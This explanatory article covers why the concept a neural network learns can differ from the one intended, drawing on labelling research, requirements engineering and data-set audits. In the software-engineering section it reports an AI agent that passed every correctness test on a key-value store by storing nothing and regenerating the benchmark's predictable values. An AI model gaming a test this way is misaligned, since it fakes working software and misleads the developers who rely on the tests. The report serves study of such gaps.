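# The specification gap in neural networks: why the concept learned can differ from the concept intended

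## The four concepts and the gaps between them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Developers build one when they cannot easily write down the rule they want, such as a rule for deciding which scans show a tumour, which emails are spam or which comments are abusive. They collect examples, attach an answer (a label) to each, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. They can then use the network on inputs that nobody has labelled.

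Here, a concept is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Two concepts are the same if they always give the same outputs, even if people would describe them differently. This definition leaves out what goes on in anyone's head or inside the network, but it makes disagreement measurable, since one can count the inputs in a batch on which two concepts differ. The specification gap is the difference between the concept that would serve the network's purpose and the concept that the trained network follows. Poor training can cause this gap, but the developers may also misjudge what they need, and the labels may record something other than what the developers believe.

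### Training and testing

To train a network, a developer chooses a loss, a formula whose value is large when the network's answers are far from the labels and small when they are close. Training then gradually changes the parameters to reduce the loss. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that choosing the loss already replaces the developer's intended aim with a narrower one. The developer wants an image classifier to classify any image correctly, but the loss expresses the aim of misclassifying as few images as possible in one particular collection.

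Developers usually check a network by held-out testing. They split the labelled data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, meaning that they contain the same kinds of input in about the same proportions, with labels that arose in the same way. A good held-out score therefore shows that the network has not merely memorised its training examples, but it gives little evidence of how the network will perform on other kinds of input.

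Once in use, a network often receives inputs of a different kind from those it was trained on, which researchers call a change of distribution. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) give the example of a spam filter that is trained on one group of users' mail and then used for a new user, whose mail is different. They prove that the filter's error for the new user is at most the sum of its error for the old users, a measure of how much the old and new mail differ, and a measure of how much the old and new users disagree about what spam is. Held-out testing estimates only the error for the old users.

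In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on held-out pictures made in the same way cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had been going by position. A rule like this, which scores well on the data by using a cue that is not part of the intended concept, is called a shortcut. The cue is called a spurious feature.

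Nothing in the pictures favoured position over shape. The network's preference for position came from its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some rules that fit the data and not others. This network was fully connected, so each unit took input from every unit in the layer before it. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues note, and so would have learned a different rule from the same data.

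### Four concepts

It helps to distinguish four concepts between the purpose and the trained network. This division is a way to organize findings from several fields whose researchers seldom cite one another, and no single author proposed it as a theory.

The intended concept is the rule that would serve the developers' purpose in building the network, including in cases nobody has thought of. No one has a full statement of this rule. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, explains why. People can often judge specific behaviour more easily than they can state the general rule behind their judgement, and they discover part of what they want by watching a system do something they don't want. For example, a manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.

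The developer's mental model is what the developers believe the concept to be and what they believe their data and network capture. It can therefore be wrong about the need or about the data. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes an example of the second error, involving a widely used data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The labels come from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility were classed as poisonous. The data set does not record which ones. A developer who takes "poisonous" literally therefore misunderstands the data, even though the cautious label may suit someone gathering mushrooms to eat.

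The data set's implicit concept is the rule or rules that its examples and labels support. It depends on decisions that the finished data set seldom shows. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each human label as a measurement, which reflects the property of interest but also the annotator's habits of thought and the setting in which the annotator worked. Decisions about categories matter as much. Högberg and colleagues recount how a team trained a network to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and reached 74% accuracy, then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, trained again and reached 92%. The accuracy figures don't show which set of labels is right, because that depends on the distinctions people need when choosing a rover's landing site. Sometimes the label is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what is actually wanted.

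A finite data set also rarely determines a single rule. The labels give answers only for the inputs in the set, so two rules that agree on every example can disagree on any other input, as in the stars and moons example. Researchers call this underspecification when the competing rules also do equally well on held-out data.

The learnable optimum is the rule that scores best on the data among those the given architecture, training method and budget can reach. It can score worse than the best rule on the data, because the network may be unable to represent that rule or training may be unable to find it. A single trained network only approximates the learnable optimum, and the rule it ends up following is the learned concept.

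Statistical learning theory has a standard way to divide up the shortfall, which Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out. They compare the trained network with the best of all possible rules, scoring both on the whole population of inputs, and split the difference in loss into three parts that add up exactly:

- approximation error, because the architecture cannot express the best rule;
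- estimation error, because training uses a finite sample in place of the population;
- optimization error, because the training procedure stops before it finds the best available parameters, often on purpose.

None of the parts can be negative, and Maier and colleagues argue that in practice none is zero. If so, a trained network almost surely misses its own objective, however well its developers chose that objective. Maier and colleagues also argue for a limit on how far anyone should optimise general-purpose AI, but that conclusion needs many further premises, and the decomposition does not depend on it. The decomposition takes the objective as given, so it covers only the later part of the path from purpose to network.

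### A filter for abusive comments

In an invented example, a company that runs a discussion forum wants a filter to keep abusive comments from driving people away. The intended concept is comments that would drive people away. The team, however, thinks of abuse as insults and threats against a person, which leaves out sly mockery of a whole group. The team hires annotators, who see each comment without the surrounding thread and tend to mark coarse language as abuse, including jokes between friends. It then trains a network on their labels.

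If we could look up every rule's verdict on 1,000 comments that the filter processes in use, we might find that the purpose and the team's mental model differ on 40, the mental model and the labelling rule on 70, and the labelling rule and the network on 50. The last figure covers both the gap between the labels and the learnable optimum and the gap between that optimum and this particular network. On how many comments would the network differ from the purpose?

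The answer is at most 160. Suppose that the network and the purpose disagree about some comment. Then two neighbouring rules on the path from purpose to mental model to labels to network must disagree about it as well, because if all the neighbours agreed, the two ends would agree too. Every failure therefore appears in at least one of the three counts, and there cannot be more failures than 40 + 70 + 50. Writing d(f, g) for the share of inputs on which the rules f and g differ, this is

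d(purpose, network) ≤ d(purpose, mental model) + d(mental model, labels) + d(labels, network) = 0.04 + 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.16.

Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality, because a direct route is never longer than a detour. Ben-David and colleagues use it to prove one of their bounds. The simple addition works when an answer is either right or wrong. For networks that output a number and are scored by squared error, *Learning from Multiple Sources* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2008) proves only a weaker version, in which the bound is twice the sum of two steps.

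The total reaches 160 if the three groups of comments do not overlap. It can also be 0. The filter has only two possible outputs, so a second disagreement about the same comment reverses the first. Suppose that the disagreements fall as follows:

- on 30 comments the team misjudges the purpose, and the annotators depart from the team's view and so return to the right answer;
- on 40 comments the team is right, the annotators are wrong, and the network departs from the annotators;
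- on 10 comments the team is wrong, the annotators follow the team, and the network departs from both.

These groups give the counts of 40, 70 and 50, but the network serves the purpose on all 1,000 comments. (With a third output, such as "send to a moderator", two disagreements would not necessarily cancel.) This lucky result is fragile, because the network differs from the labels on 50 comments and is right about all of them. Training it further until it matched every label would introduce 50 failures.

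The team sees none of this when it tests the network on held-out comments. If these resemble the comments met in use, the network's outputs match the labels about 95% of the time. This accuracy measures only the last step, from labels to network, and is compatible with anything from no failures to 160 per 1,000. A larger held-out set would make the 95% more precise but wouldn't narrow that range, because the new labels would come from the same annotators under the same instructions. To learn about the earlier steps, the team would need verdicts from people who judge by the purpose, preferably on comments chosen because the candidate rules give different results for them. A test on inputs chosen this way is called a stress test.

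All of these counts come from one stream of comments. If new users with their own slang join the forum, every count may change even if the three rules and the network stay the same.

### The same gaps under other names

Researchers in several fields have made similar distinctions. In AI safety, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adopt Ortega and Maini's (2018) distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implements. They call the difference misspecification and trace it to the data, to the training process, or to a failure to settle what the system should do on unfamiliar inputs. Rudner and Toner describe a further level, the revealed specification, which is the behaviour people observe in use. In their example, the ideal specification is that a robot moves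 a mug promptly without breaking anything, the design specification is a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises delay, and the revealed specification is what the robot then does. If the ideal specification is taken literally as the designer's intentions, it merges the intended concept with the mental model, so the 40 comments on which the forum's team misjudged its own purpose would not count as misspecification.

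Software engineers start from written requirements. Krentsel and colleagues define the requirement gap as the difference between what the people responsible want and what the requirements state. The model gap is the difference between the conditions developers assume and the real world ("model" here does not mean a neural network). Their main example is an AI agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but its program stored nothing and instead regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on the fly. There was a requirement gap because nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. There was also a model gap because real clients do not send predictable values. Krentsel and colleagues also define an evaluation gap, which occurs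 when a test accepts a program that breaks the written requirements. A formal proof can close this gap for fixed requirements and assumptions. Held-out testing of a neural network checks for a similar gap, but the labels have to serve as both the requirements and the test.

Social scientists have long worked with quantities that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such a quantity a construct and the procedure for measuring it an operationalization. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and using a person's income to measure it is a very simple operationalization. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) combines these terms with those of software engineering. It treats high-level requirements such as fairness as constructs, and the data sets and metrics that developers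 use to assess them as proxies.

The closest match to the four-way division is in *Position*, where Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a scheme from political science to the evaluation of AI systems. Their running example, text that demeans social groups, resembles the comment filter. The background concept covers everything people might mean by such text. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that names particular groups and patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. Measurement instruments, such as annotators and their guidelines, apply the definition to produce the measurements. In one of their illustrations, a colleague notices that the list of patterns omits common slurs. More careful annotation under the same definition would not fix this, because the fault is in the definition.

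| Division used here | AI safety | Software engineering | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | Ideal specification | Stakeholder intent | Background concept |
| Developer's mental model | Not separate from the ideal specification | Requirements and assumed environment, where written down | Systematized concept |
| Data set's implicit concept | Design specification (data) | Requirements as the tests apply them | Instruments and measurements |
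| Learnable optimum | Design specification (training process) | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Learned concept | Revealed specification | Implementation | A classifier, when it serves as an instrument |

The matches are rough. In the top row, an intended concept is a single rule, whereas a background concept is a collection of meanings that people may dispute. The idea of a background concept probably fits abusive comments better, because the targets of abuse, the forum's moderators and the people whose comments are removed may each want a different filter. The count of 40 in the example then depends on whose purpose one takes as the standard.

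## Studies of how developers and labellers settle what they mean

The team building the comment filter had a fixed purpose, idea of abuse and labelling rule. Real teams often work these out as they go, and the data they have can influence the goals they choose.

### From a business aim to a prediction target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, follow one such project. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, taking notes and conducting more than 50 interviews. The project belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The trade calls these people leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

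The teams first had to decide what "better" meant. Some colleagues thought it depended on a lead's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on a definition everyone could accept: a lead is good for a dealer if that dealer could finance the purchase. To train a model on this definition, they needed records of dealers' decisions, but few dealers shared them.

The teams then turned to credit scores, which strongly affect whether a dealer approves a loan. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. The business analysts knew from market research, and partly from hearsay, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the task became predicting whether a lead's score was above 500.

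Each step was a reasonable response to a practical problem, but together they changed what was being predicted. Under the agreed definition, a person could be a good lead for one dealer and a bad lead for another. A rule based only on credit scores rates a person the same for every dealer, so even a perfect prediction of the score could not have matched the definition.

The models did little better than chance, partly because so many leads fell in the range that straddled 500, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure by the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, and no longer mentioned the difficulty of saying what a good lead is. Passi and Barocas saw similar shifts in several other projects, but they chose this case because it showed the process especially clearly, so we can't infer from it how common such shifts are.

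Higher accuracy would not have revealed that the question had changed, because the test labels, like those for the comment filter, would have had the same faults as the training labels.

Customers can also misunderstand test results. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. One said that customers do not understand performance measures. Another gave the example of a program meant to find errors in a data set where 10% of the records contain one. A program that never reports an error is right 90% of the time, so a customer who asks only for 90% accuracy could receive a useless program. Vogelsang and Borg argue that data scientists now make many decisions, such as which data to use and what to optimise, that require an understanding of the business and its customers. They suggest treating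 data requirements as a new class of software requirement. The interviews show that such misunderstandings happen, but four are too few to estimate how often.

### What labelling instructions leave open

Carmakers often buy software, data and labels from other companies, so they need to tell those companies what they want. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven interview sessions with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The companies build or support software that recognises pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs. The researchers then discussed their preliminary findings with 25 practitioners, five of whom they had already interviewed.

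The interviewees lacked clear specifications for the data they needed and for how annotators should label it. They also found it hard to see how colleagues or suppliers had selected data, and they had no common measure of how varied a data set was. Without such a measure, a carmaker cannot easily specify in a contract how much variety it needs or check whether the supplier has delivered it.

One interviewee described using the network's own uncertainty to decide which data to add. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes the data set depend on what an earlier network was uncertain about. If that network was confidently wrong about some kind of scene, this method would not lead anyone to collect more of it.

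Similar problems remained several years later. For *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues conducted 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. They asked about annotation requirements, the instructions and standards for what annotators should mark and how. One unresolved question was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One participant warned that annotators could differ in how they interpreted an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. Supervisors sometimes changed a label simply because they read the instructions differently.

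Teams often discovered these gaps only after annotation had begun. They then revised the instructions and sometimes sent finished batches back for correction. One participant saw no way to write guidelines that were both concise and complete. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, describe the same difficulty with paid online labellers. Comprehensive instructions often take too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and screening out poor workers does not help when conscientious workers interpret incomplete instructions in different ways.

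From their interviews, Saeeda and colleagues report that companies keep traceable, version-controlled guidelines and refine them through feedback, but also that some definitions are ad hoc and version control is sometimes missing. This inconsistency may reflect differences between companies, or between their official procedures and daily work. A second study, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), sorts annotation errors into types, and practitioners found its list useful for tracing causes and improving guidelines. Like the first study, it covers six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, so it may not be independent evidence.

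Interviews are a good way to learn how a gap arises, because the people involved can describe an ambiguous instruction or a change halfway through a project. They are a poor way to learn how large the gap is. Saeeda and colleagues describe a causal chain from poor instructions to poor labels to poor performance, but their evidence for it is what participants told them. Two researchers agreed closely when they sorted the participants' statements into themes, which shows that they understood the transcripts in the same way. It does not show that the participants were right about the causes. To measure the effect of the construction-worker question, someone would have to label the same images under both answers, train networks on each set and compare them. (Audits, which come later, measure the faults in finished labels.)

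### Two kinds of mistake

Developers can be wrong about the purpose or about what their data or network captures. At CarCorp, if dealers stayed or left for reasons unrelated to financing, the teams were wrong about the purpose when they defined a good lead. If many people with scores above 500 could not get a loan, the teams were wrong about what their label captured. The customer who is satisfied with 90% accuracy is wrong about what the network captures.

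The comment filter's team made both mistakes, the first about its purpose and the second about its annotators' labels.

Developers need different evidence to correct each of these mistakes. Dealers or forum members can tell developers that they have misunderstood the need. To find out that the labels or the network do not follow the rule they have in mind, developers have to look at examples of the labels or the network's outputs. Correcting only the misunderstanding of the need can even make the data match the developers' idea less well. For example, if the forum's team learns that sly mockery drives many people away and changes its idea of abuse to include it, the labels it has already collected will still follow the old instructions.

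### How a concept changes during labelling

The same thing can happen to one person while labelling. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this concept evolution. A labeller starts with a rough idea of the category and soon meets an example that the idea does not settle. They have to decide how to label it, and that decision influences how they label similar examples. A later example may make the decision look wrong, so the labeller changes it. The earlier labels still follow the old decision unless the labeller goes back and revises them.

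Suppose one annotator labels 1,000 comments for the forum, of which 50 are coarse jokes between friends, spread evenly through the set. At first the annotator labels these jokes "abuse". After 400 comments, the annotator decides they are harmless and labels the remaining jokes "acceptable". The finished data set then has 20 jokes labelled "abuse" and 30 labelled "acceptable".

The network's training data does not include the order in which the annotator worked. If the network cannot distinguish the two groups of jokes and gives them all the same answer, it fits the labels best by classifying them as acceptable, which contradicts only 20 labels. If the annotator had changed their mind after 600 comments instead, 30 jokes would be labelled "abuse" and 20 "acceptable". The network would then fit the labels best by classifying all the jokes as abuse, following the rule the annotator had abandoned.

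A random held-out sample would contain about the same mixture of labels. If the network got everything else right, it would score about 98% in both cases. But by the annotator's final standard, it would make no mistakes in the first case and get 5% of comments wrong in the second. The rule it learned would depend on when the annotator changed their mind.

To see whether labels changed over time, Kulesza and colleagues asked nine machine learning experts to label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that the experts agreed with their own earlier labels 81.7% of the time on average, so a typical expert changed about 37 of the 200.

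Some of those changes could be slips of attention. To check, the researchers used a test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction. If a labeller follows the same rule both times but makes random slips, about as many pages should move from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". This holds even if the labeller slips more often on one kind of page, because the slips are equally likely in either session. An imbalance suggests that the labeller's rule has become stricter or looser. Six of the nine experts showed a significant imbalance. The other three may have changed their concepts too, because the test can miss a change of rule that moves equal numbers of pages both ways.

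Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. This figure includes contradictions caused by uncertainty and carelessness as well as by concept evolution.

People who judge text produced by a language model revise their standards in much the same way. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, asked nine practitioners to develop automatic checks for a model that extracted the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Each participant marked outputs as good or bad while a tool suggested criteria and wrote candidate checks for each criterion. The tool then selected the checks that best matched the participant's marks.

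Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, and they revised those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items.

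It is hard to say whether this second kind of drift is an improvement. The two participants may have realised that the original criterion was stricter than the task needed, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. The sequence of their marks would not settle this, because the answer depends on how someone intends to use the extracted names.

Marks can also be consistent without being good. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A data set made this way could pass a consistency test while preserving a rule that its author no longer accepts.

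The study also shows how someone can be wrong about what a check captures. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags. One participant meant that the model should not extract "Nike" at all if the tweet contained "#Nike". Another accepted "Nike" as long as the hash sign was gone. The tool gave both the same code, which looked for the hash sign in the output. This matched the second participant's criterion but not the first's. Further marking could not help the first participant, because every candidate check misread the criterion in the same way.

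Participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes and might have settled on stable criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. The researchers did not test this over a longer period. The participants were also experienced developers who had answered a call for people interested in checking automatic evaluators, so less experienced people might behave differently.

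### Relabelling after a definition changes

When people revise a concept, they need to find the old labels that no longer fit it. This is easiest when the concept is an explicit rule. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) gives the example of a rule that picks out payments above 5,000. If a company lowers the threshold to 3,000, the correct label changes only for payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000, even though nothing about those payments has changed. If Q is the old rule, Q′ is the new one and z is a stored record, the records that need a new label are

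{z : Q(z) ≠ Q′(z)}.

Lamaakal's method finds these records by comparing the two rules and using stored information about which conditions determined each old label. It relabels the clear cases automatically, sends ambiguous ones to people, and updates the existing predictor without retraining it from scratch.

Across tests that included financial and cybersecurity data, the method reprocessed 14.7% of the old records and kept 94.6% of the affected ones for reconsideration, missing about one in 20. The updated predictor reached 92.3% accuracy. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining.

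A labeller who has changed their mind about coarse jokes usually cannot state their old and new rules exactly enough to compare them. Kulesza and colleagues offer a partial substitute called structured labelling, in which labellers sort similar items into named groups within the "yes" and "no" piles. A labeller who has put all the coarse jokes in one group can later move the whole group from "abuse" to "acceptable". One version of their tool also recommends groups and shows similar items.

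In the experiments, people who used structured labelling revised their labels more, ended up with more consistent labels, and preferred it to ordinary labelling. The extra revisions are a good sign, since the tool is meant to make it easier for people to change labels after reconsidering. But greater consistency does not show that people reached a better concept, and the groups that labellers make help only if they contain the relevant items together.

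Other people can also show developers where a concept needs revising. Park and colleagues (2024) tested a tool called DynamicLabels, which shows developers the labels that crowd workers suggest for a data set. In a study with 16 participants, the feedback helped them notice conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked. Developers still have to decide which suggestions fit their purpose.

### Training data as requirements

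Engineers who write safety-critical software start with high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to implement. In a learned system, nobody writes low-level requirements for the network's behaviour. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that the training data take their place, because the data, the learning algorithm and the network's structure together determine that behaviour.

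If training data serve as requirements, engineers should check them as carefully as they check requirements. Banks and Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, take seven properties that low-level requirements must have under an aviation standard and translate them into nine properties of data. For example, the data should reflect the intent of the high-level requirement, be consistent with one another, and cover equipment failures as well as normal operation.

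Their invented example is a network that uses height, speed and acceleration to tell whether a drone has landed on a rough strip. A very smooth landing in wet conditions might produce almost the same readings as flight, because reflections can distort the altimeter's reading and the accelerometers register little movement. The data would then contain similar readings with different labels. More examples of the same kind might not solve the problem, and the engineers might have to add a sensor. They would also need examples in which one instrument fails, such as landings where the altimeter still shows 100 feet.

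On this view, the car industry's missing specifications matter because a carmaker that does not know how a supplier chose its images, or how annotators labelled construction workers, does not fully know what requirements it has given the network.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because a set of examples records what happened and how someone labelled it, but not why. Rob Ashmore illustrates why the reason matters in the University of York's *The importance of intent*. Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it to slow down, must be available only when it is on the ground. Engineers could fit a switch to each main wheel strut and require both switches to detect weight. But a switch might break, so they might also accept one switch together with a spinning wheel. In a crosswind, the aircraft may touch down on one side first, and on a wet runway, the wheel may slide without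 spinning.

Engineers find these cases by thinking about the requirement's purpose. If their training data contain only dry, level landings with working switches, a rule that fails in a crosswind could fit the data as well as one that handles crosswinds.

Written requirements have a similar problem, since the phrase "on the ground" does not mention crosswinds either. But an engineer can ask what the phrase should mean in a new situation, whereas the training procedure has only the examples. Ashmore proposes using the intent to list important cases, then checking whether the training data and the tests cover them. The data still serve as requirements, but they cannot be the only ones, because people need a source for the intent outside the data to check whether the data reflect it. Written specifications can provide part of that source. For example, *Towards Perspective-Based Specification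 of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, 2022) proposes a template of 45 concerns.

Annotators also need to know what their labels are for. An interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study said that annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things. Annotators who know that the car must avoid hitting people have a reason to mark a construction worker as someone to avoid, even if the instructions mention only pedestrians.

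## Audits of data sets and of systems in use

Researchers audit finished data sets and working systems to measure how much a concept changes while a team builds a data set. They relabel examples, search for cues that reveal the answers, or compare a system's outputs with what later happened to the people it scored.

Audits have found five ways that building a data set can change the concept a network learns from it. A proxy label can replace the quantity people want. Skewed sampling can leave out some kinds of cases and overrepresent others. Instructions to annotators can force one label on an ambiguous case, and pooling their labels can hide disagreement between them. The collection process can also leave traces in the data that predict the label.

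### Health-care costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who most need the extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Unlike most outside auditors, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

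The algorithm was supposed to predict need, but its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost is a plausible proxy, since sicker patients generally cost more and insurers already record it. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, whose costs at the median score were $5,147 and $4,995.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including practical barriers to reaching care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.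 The developers had excluded race from the inputs, but this could not remove the disparity because it came from the label, cost.

To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors considered everyone above the 55th percentile for enrollment, but their review corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

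The researchers then isolated the effect of the label by training three predictors in the same way on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only illnesses that a doctor has recorded, so people who struggle to see a doctor look healthier than they are. The study also used laboratory results, which partly guard against this problem and showed the same pattern. A harder problem is that the programme should arguably go to the patients who would benefit most, and neither cost nor illness measures benefit. The health systems assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most.

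The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, Becker's Hospital Review reported. In a simulation, using a label that took health into account reduced the bias by 84%, according to Healthcare Dive.

### One label for a picture of several things

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have long used its 50,000 validation images to compare image classifiers. Each image has one label, usually the search term the data set's builders used to find it. Crowd workers confirmed that the image showed an object of that kind. But confirming that a picture shows a pier is different from choosing its class out of 1,000, because the same picture can also show a cliff and a bridge.

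In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set. They trained seven annotators to draw a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once and name its class. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed none from any class. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), put this last figure at about 5%. Some errors were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier, but others were hard for a non-expert to spot. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, which looks nearly the same. The team identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

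The auditors had to make some labeling decisions themselves. They had planned to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each annotator looked for tiny ones, so they changed the rule midway. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Another team could reasonably have made different decisions and would then have found a different error rate.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Guo compares the new labels with an earlier relabelling from 2020, in which raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new audit and 15.7% according to the older one, and the two agree on whether a label is right for 86% of images. If the verdicts differ on 14% of images, the share that both audits call wrong is

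(11.1% + 15.7% − 14%) / 2 ≈ 6.4%.

Only a little over half of the labels marked wrong in the new audit, and about two fifths of those in the older one, were marked wrong in both. Some disagreements must be auditors' mistakes, but others reflect different ideas of what makes a label right.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These figures are lower bounds because the workers checked only the labels that the models had flagged.

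### Sampling the cases that models get wrong

Accurate labels can still support the wrong rule if the data set contains the wrong mixture of cases. Suppose the forum's team sends annotators only comments that users have reported. Nobody reports a coarse joke between friends, so the labels hardly constrain how the filter treats such jokes.

Sampling can also change how accurate the labels are. Once models do well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the examples that models get wrong. These can include examples where the model's answer is right and the label is wrong, though researchers usually assume that they are difficult cases, such as partly hidden objects or unusual views.

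To measure this effect, Guo applied such filters to ImageNet's validation images and checked the surviving labels against the new audit. In the strictest test, 1,892 images survived because all 66 classifiers got them wrong. Of the 1,833 on which the audit gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the full set. Only 11% were the kind of image such a filter is meant to find, one with a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier could name.

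The result follows from a simple formula. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the full set, f the share of images that survive the filter and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

θ = πc / f.

With π = 0.111, f = 0.038 and θ = 0.61, c is about 0.21, so about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

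Published test sets have the same problem to varying degrees. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to classify in any of 324 zoomed crops, and 32% of its images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also started with images that a model got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. When an annotator labelled a sample without seeing the original labels, about 10% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, roughly the same as in ImageNet. Human selection may explain the lower error rate, although ImageNet-A's filter also considered only 200 classes, which weakens the filter's effect.

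### Traces of the collection process

Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery, so pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may contain ink more often than pictures of harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether ink affected a network approved in Europe as a medical device. The study used images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink, and also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

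The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. After cropping, it cleared 97.2%, leaving three false alarms. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

If a clinic had tested the network only on melanomas, the ink would have seemed to improve it. Testing it on harmless moles revealed the problem because the ink was the only intended difference between the two sets of pictures. But the network did better on cropped images than on unmarked ones, so other features around the mole may also have affected it. The experiment shows that ink raised the network's melanoma scores. The likely cause is a link between ink and melanoma in the training images, but only an audit of those images could confirm that link.

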